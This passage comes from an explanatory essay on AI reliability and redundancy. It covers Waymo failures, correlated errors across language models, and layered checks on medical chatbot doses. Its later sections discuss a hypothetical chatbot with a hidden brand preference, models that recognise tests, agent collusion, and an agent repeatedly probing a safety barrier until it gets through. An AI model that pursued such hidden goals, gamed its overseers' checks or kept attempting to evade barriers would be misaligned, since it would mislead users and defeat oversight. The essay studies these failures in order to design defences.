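Part of the difference may come from the consistency formula. When a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 50%, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the consistency score for a while. But robustness and predictability don't have this problem, and a user would be right to distrust an agent that succeeds only half the time. Developers have released stronger models since the study, and some may do better.

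The researchers deliberately leave out alignment. Suppose a medical chatbot had learned to steer parents towards one brand of painkiller but always gave the correct dose. If the test checked only the dose, the chatbot could score well on all four dimensions.

### When use differs from the test

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of task in the test. Suppose all 1,000 dose questions state the child's weight, and the chatbot answers them perfectly. If one parent in ten leaves the weight out, and the chatbot then assumes a wrong one 20% of the time, 2% of its answers in real use will be wrong. That is almost seven times the 0.3% upper bound from the test, and ten thousand more questions of the original kind wouldn't reveal these errors.

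A developer can fix this by collecting questions that real parents ask. The problem is harder to correct in a system with a wrong goal, because the system may act differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Extra trials don't help if they all measure only the system's behaviour under test.

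The school bus incidents offer some support for Google DeepMind's more optimistic view that ordinary safety engineering and more capable systems will deal with most mistakes. Waymo's engineers traced the original fault within weeks, and the later incidents exposed at least one weakness outside the driving software. If the record since March holds up, the usual cycle of failure, diagnosis and repair has worked, though it took months and Waymo was lucky that no child was hit.

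That cycle depends on somebody noticing the failures. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, and the district reported what they recorded. A parent who gives a child a slightly wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may never find out, and neither will the chatbot's developer.

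## How redundancy catches errors, and when it fails

If nobody is likely to notice a wrong dose afterwards, a check has to catch it before the parent reads it. Engineers do this with redundancy, adding extra components or checks that keep a system safe when one of them fails. Redundancy can greatly reduce failures, but only if the components or checks rarely fail together.

### Voting among three

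Suppose three computers each get an answer wrong with probability p, independently of one another, and the system adopts whatever answer at least two of them give. It can fail if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three computers vote and each is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so the system fails once in about 3,400 answers, while a single computer fails once in 100. Voting helps only if each computer is usually right. At p = 0.5 it makes no difference, and at p = 0.6 the system fails 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single computer.

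The formula slightly overestimates how often voting fails on questions with many possible answers. If two chatbots give different wrong doses, no dose has a majority, and the system can refer the parent to a pharmacist. The dangerous case is when two chatbots give the same wrong dose, because that dose then has a majority.

### One cause, three failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several supposedly independent components at once. Engineers often estimate the effect by assuming that a fixed share, β (beta), of each component's failures affects all the components together. Let p be 0.01 again and β be 0.1.

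The shared failures have a probability of βp = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Voting can't stop them because all three computers are wrong.

Each computer's separate failures have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Voting works on these, and reduces them to

3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.00024

Adding the two parts gives about 0.0012. With the shared cause included, the vote makes failures about eight times rarer instead of 34 times, and four-fifths of the remaining failures come from that cause. Using five computers and a majority of three only lowers the total to 0.001. Halving β with the original three computers lowers it to about 0.0008, so an engineer who can afford only one improvement should usually make the components less alike.

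### Programs written separately

Software engineers hoped to lower β through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, who separates reliability from safety, tested whether programs developed independently also fail independently.

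Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on about one input in the million. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable but failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, quotes the original conclusion, which rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

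This can happen even when the programmers don't copy from one another. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a random half of those. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on 25 inputs in a million (0.005²). They fail together on 2,500, because the same inputs are hard for every version. A majority vote among three such versions still gets half of the hard inputs wrong, so it fails as often as one version alone.

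Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work, and that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Their result shows that nobody can calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't show that voting is useless. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes to how programmers work would do little to reduce the shared faults.

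Cost was the other obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all three versions, it may misread the specification in the same way each time.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

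Two language models can disagree about many things and still fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of up to 349 models at a time. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

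Models were more likely to give the same wrong answers if they came from the same developer, shared a basic architecture or were similar in size. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

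Goel, Strüber and colleagues likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. A developer who replaces both the chatbot and its checker with stronger models may therefore get fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them will pass the check.

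An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that all 37 models tested gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions. If each model had independently had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one ten-millionth. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, the most popular one should have drawn about 23% of the models, but the actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. Some of the 160 questions may have errors in the answer key, which would also make all the models appear to fail together.

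The correlation looks strong in forecasting too, but part of it comes from the uncertainty of the events and isn't evidence of a shared fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Each error is the model's probability minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcome. Two excellent forecasters who both give a 70% chance of rain will both be off by 0.7 if it stays dry. The paper also found signs that some outcomes had leaked into the models' training data.

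Agents built on the same model are the extreme case of correlated failure. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents failed together so often that multiplying their separate failure rates gave meaningless results.

### Duplicate parts in a car

Redundancy suits cars better, because many of their components fail for different physical reasons. Low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. In February 2026, Waymo said of its sixth-generation sensors that lidar and radar keep working where rain, grime or darkness limits the cameras, and that short-range lidar adds exact distances to the cameras' view of the area close to the car.

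The sensors don't overlap completely. Only the cameras can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Lidar can measure a cone's position but can't read the words "ramp closed". *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2020), Waymo's safety report, credits colour vision with helping to spot construction zones, school buses and emergency lights, which its cars later had trouble with. All the sensors also feed one driving program, which can misclassify an object that every sensor has measured correctly.

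Extra sensors can also cause false alarms. Suppose two sensors each detect a non-existent obstacle in one scene in 1,000. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle will brake needlessly in about two scenes in 1,000. Braking only when both detect one would eliminate almost all false alarms, but the car would miss any pedestrian that either sensor missed. Uber's engineers faced the same choice before the Tempe crash, and they responded to frequent false alarms by delaying emergency braking by one second.

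Waymo argues that its driverless miles, by then more than 200 million, show that cameras alone are not enough for safe service at scale. The miles show that a car with all three kinds of sensor can have a good record, but not how a car with cameras alone would have done on the same roads.

Waymo also duplicates the parts that steer and stop the car. The 2020 report lists a second full braking system, two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies, two independent power sources for critical functions, and two sets of control wiring. Two motion-tracking units check each other. At that time, a secondary computer ran in the background to stop the car if the main one failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a newer design in which two halves of the computer normally share the work and either can take over from the other.

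The driving computer from the earlier example, which fails on average once in 10,000 hours, shows how much a duplicate can help. Suppose each car has two, and when one fails, the other needs a minute to bring the car to a safe stop. In a ten-hour shift, the chance that either one fails is about 0.2%, and the chance that the other then fails within the following minute is one in 600,000. In a fleet of 3,791 cars, each running one shift a day, both computers in a car would fail before it could stop about once in 200 years.

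If a tenth of each computer's failures came from a shared cause, such as a leak in the cooling system, both computers in a car would fail together two or three times a week across the fleet. The long interval between these double failures came almost entirely from assuming that the computers fail independently.

Software flaws are worse still, because β is close to 1 for two computers that run the same program. When the Waymo car entered the water in San Antonio, a second braking system would have made no difference, because the software never commanded a full stop. The 2020 list does include one safeguard against such failures, independent collision-avoidance systems that slow or stop Waymo's cars if the main system doesn't detect or respond to an object in their path. Such a system might have helped in Tempe, but it would probably do nothing about an empty closed lane or a stopped school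 bus, where the car's path is clear but driving on is dangerous.

If the remaining parts can't continue the trip, the car stops. Waymo's software runs thousands of fault checks a second, and the car pulls over or halts where it is, depending on the road, the traffic and the fault. Stopping is a good fallback in most places, but the Cruise car in San Francisco caused harm while pulling over. In November 2026, Waymo cars stopped in or before flooded streets in the same city and blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A car halted in a flooded street is still far better than one in Salado Creek, but halted cars become a hazard when ambulances need the street or when hundreds stop at once.

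### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply. This redundancy is sensible for a single car at a broken light, since a person checks the software, but that evening hundreds of cars needed confirmation from the same assistants.

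Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission in January 2026 that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it.

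According to Waymo, requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, which slowed replies. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo had earlier said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation rule dated from its early, more cautious period.

The city's records support much of this. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars from 2 pm to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, which fits a growing backlog. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were on hold for most of the two and a half hours they spent on those calls. A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

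But the trouble began before the backlog. At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm. Waymo stated that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, and that car may have stopped for another reason, such as smoke or a fire engine. The hotline had been slow long before the power cut. In June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

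The published numbers alone aren't enough to show that Waymo's remote assistants were overloaded. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said the company had about 70 of them, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken two minutes of an assistant's time, the total would be 233 hours of work, which 70 people could finish in under three and a half hours. For a backlog to form, the requests must have arrived in a short burst, taken longer than two minutes each, or gone to far fewer than 70 people on duty. All of these are plausible. But the company declined to say at the hearing how many cars it has for each remote operator, or how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, so nobody outside Waymo can confirm the estimate.

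Failed mobile phone networks, rather than a shortage of staff, may have stranded some of the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out these networks, and a car without a connection can't receive a reply however many assistants are free. Waymo's account doesn't mention the network failure. But the surge of requests means that many cars could still reach the company, and the dispatchers' long waits on hold suggest that it was short of staff.

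Duplicate hardware could not remove the cars' shared dependence on the power supply. The power cut put out the traffic lights, increased the number of requests and made the emergency services busier. It also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, described robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and warned against treating each car as independent when the fleet behaves as one system.

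Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. This reduces demand on the shared resource, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are most chaotic, so Waymo is relying on its software to handle dark junctions well. In NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, instead calls for backup remote operations that would still work in a catastrophe.

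### Checks on a medical answer

Developers and hospitals can put several checks between a chatbot's answer and the patient. In the earlier question about a rare drug for a child who weighs 12 kg, the right dose is 60 mg, but the model answers 120 mg 30% of the time, 60 mg 25%, 90 mg 25% and 45 mg 20%.

**Retrieval from trusted sources.** Having the chatbot look up a drug's leaflet before answering prevents most invented doses, provided a leaflet exists. An ordinary program can then catch misquotations by comparing the number in the answer with the number in the leaflet. Wrong answers still pass if the leaflet is out of date, the search returns the leaflet for a drug with a similar name, or the answer gives the right dose but omits a warning.

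**Repeated sampling.** A developer can ask the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "60 mg" and "sixty milligrams" count as one, and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

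H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. For the rare drug, H is 1.38, close to the highest value that four groups allow. For a common drug with the right dose 98% of the time and one wrong dose otherwise, it is 0.10. A developer could set an alarm at 0.7 and catch the rare drug.

Farquhar and colleagues' method misses the outdated dose from the earlier example. A model that gives the old dose 90% of the time and the new one 10% has an H of only 0.33. They designed the method to detect arbitrary inventions, which change from one attempt to the next, and it can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. It also requires random draws, because H is zero if the software always picks the most likely word. Averaging can't correct consistent errors either, as the ensembling result of Hägele and colleagues showed.

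Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of dose questions wrong, and a dose is accepted only when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If they gave the same wrong dose in 60% of those cases, a wrong dose would be accepted on 0.6% of questions. But if the second chatbot also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of questions, and a wrong dose is accepted on 3%. A second model is best at catching slips peculiar to the first, and poor at catching outdated advice and popular myths, which both models probably learned from the same web pages.

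**Fixed dose limits.** A simple rule can block any dose of this drug above 8 mg per kilogram, which is 96 mg for this 12 kg child. It stops the 120 mg answer every time, however confident the model is or often it repeats the answer. The 90 mg and 45 mg answers pass, so 45% of all answers would still be wrong. The model and the rule also use the same weight, so one wrong entry can make both fail. If the parent types 26, the child's approximate weight in pounds, into a box meant for kilograms, the limit rises to 208 mg and all three doses pass.

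**Review by a doctor or pharmacist** can catch errors that none of the other checks covers, such as a correct dose of a drug that this child shouldn't take at all. It works less well when people trust a machine's advice too much or too little, and trials have found both.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers prompted it themselves. The physicians evidently gained little from a tool that outscored them, so good advice doesn't automatically improve decisions.

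*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result for safety. In this trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received only sound advice. Since only half of the cases had bad advice, accuracy on those cases probably fell by more than 20 points. The doctors had training in AI and could overrule ChatGPT. The trial was small and used written cases, and nobody knows whether doctors would be more careful with a real patient or less careful at the end of a long shift.

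Over-reliance can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a chatbot gets one dose in ten wrong, and a pharmacist who expects mistakes catches 90% of them. One wrong dose in every 100 answers then reaches a patient. An improved version gets only one dose in 100 wrong, but after weeks of correct answers the pharmacist starts catching only half of the errors. Now one wrong dose in every 200 answers reaches a patient, so the harm to patients has only halved even though the chatbot makes a tenth as many errors. Uber's operator in Tempe and the Waymo assistant who answered "No" about the school bus were also human checks on a machine.

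If they failed independently, five checks that each catch 90% of errors would let through one error in 100,000. But a single outdated guideline can make all five miss the same error. The retrieved leaflet gives the old dose, the model repeats it consistently, the second model learned it from the same documents, the pharmacy took its limit from the old guideline, and the clinician learned the old dose at medical school. A hospital would gain more from a direct feed of changes in official guidance than from a sixth check that relies on the same knowledge.

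### When every copy has the same goal

A wrong goal is a common cause that all copies of a model share. Take the earlier chatbot that gives correct doses but steers parents towards one brand of painkiller, and suppose that it does so in 70% of suitable conversations. A developer who distrusts single answers takes a vote among three copies. The voting formula now works in the chatbot's favour:

3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 0.784

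The vote recommends the brand 78% of the time. By removing stray deviations, it has made the system pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

The other checks do little better. The dose matches the leaflet, repeated answers mostly agree and the fixed limit isn't exceeded. A second model from the same family may have the same preference. The clinician reads the recommendations one at a time and has no reason to object, because each one is reasonable.

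Measuring outcomes can reveal what these checks miss. Suppose three brands are equally good, and a pharmacy chain counts which one the chatbot recommended in 10,000 conversations. An impartial chatbot would name each about 3,333 times, give or take 50. If one brand comes up 4,000 times, the excess is about 14 times the typical chance variation. That is clear evidence of bias, even though no single answer was wrong. The count works because it doesn't rely on the model to evaluate its own answers. Pan and colleagues recommend independent verification for networks of agents. They also cite work in which interacting agents developed something like collusion, which is another reason not to let copies of a model supervise one another.

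But someone has to think to count brands, and the preference could involve something nobody counts. A system that models its overseers could also learn which totals they check.

Safety engineers can reply that they don't need to know why a system does something dangerous in order to stop it. A limit built into an infusion pump blocks a tenfold overdose whether the order came from a misplaced decimal point or from a wrong goal. The limits that Pan and colleagues recommend on an agent's authority work the same way. This argument is strong where people can specify the harm in advance and the barrier doesn't depend on the model. Such barriers are also the best available protection while investigators still disagree about which kind of failure occurred.

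A barrier is less likely to hold against a system that keeps trying to get past it. Suppose a barrier blocks 99% of dangerous actions. An error occurs more or less at random and gets through one time in 100. An agent whose goal the barrier obstructs may try another route after each refusal. If it makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, it has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Adding different kinds of barriers makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

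Engineers can limit that number directly. If they suspend the agent after its first blocked action until a person has investigated, the chance of getting through falls back to 1%. But every harmless slip then also stops the system until someone reviews it, and reviewers can be in short supply, as they were in San Francisco in December 2025.
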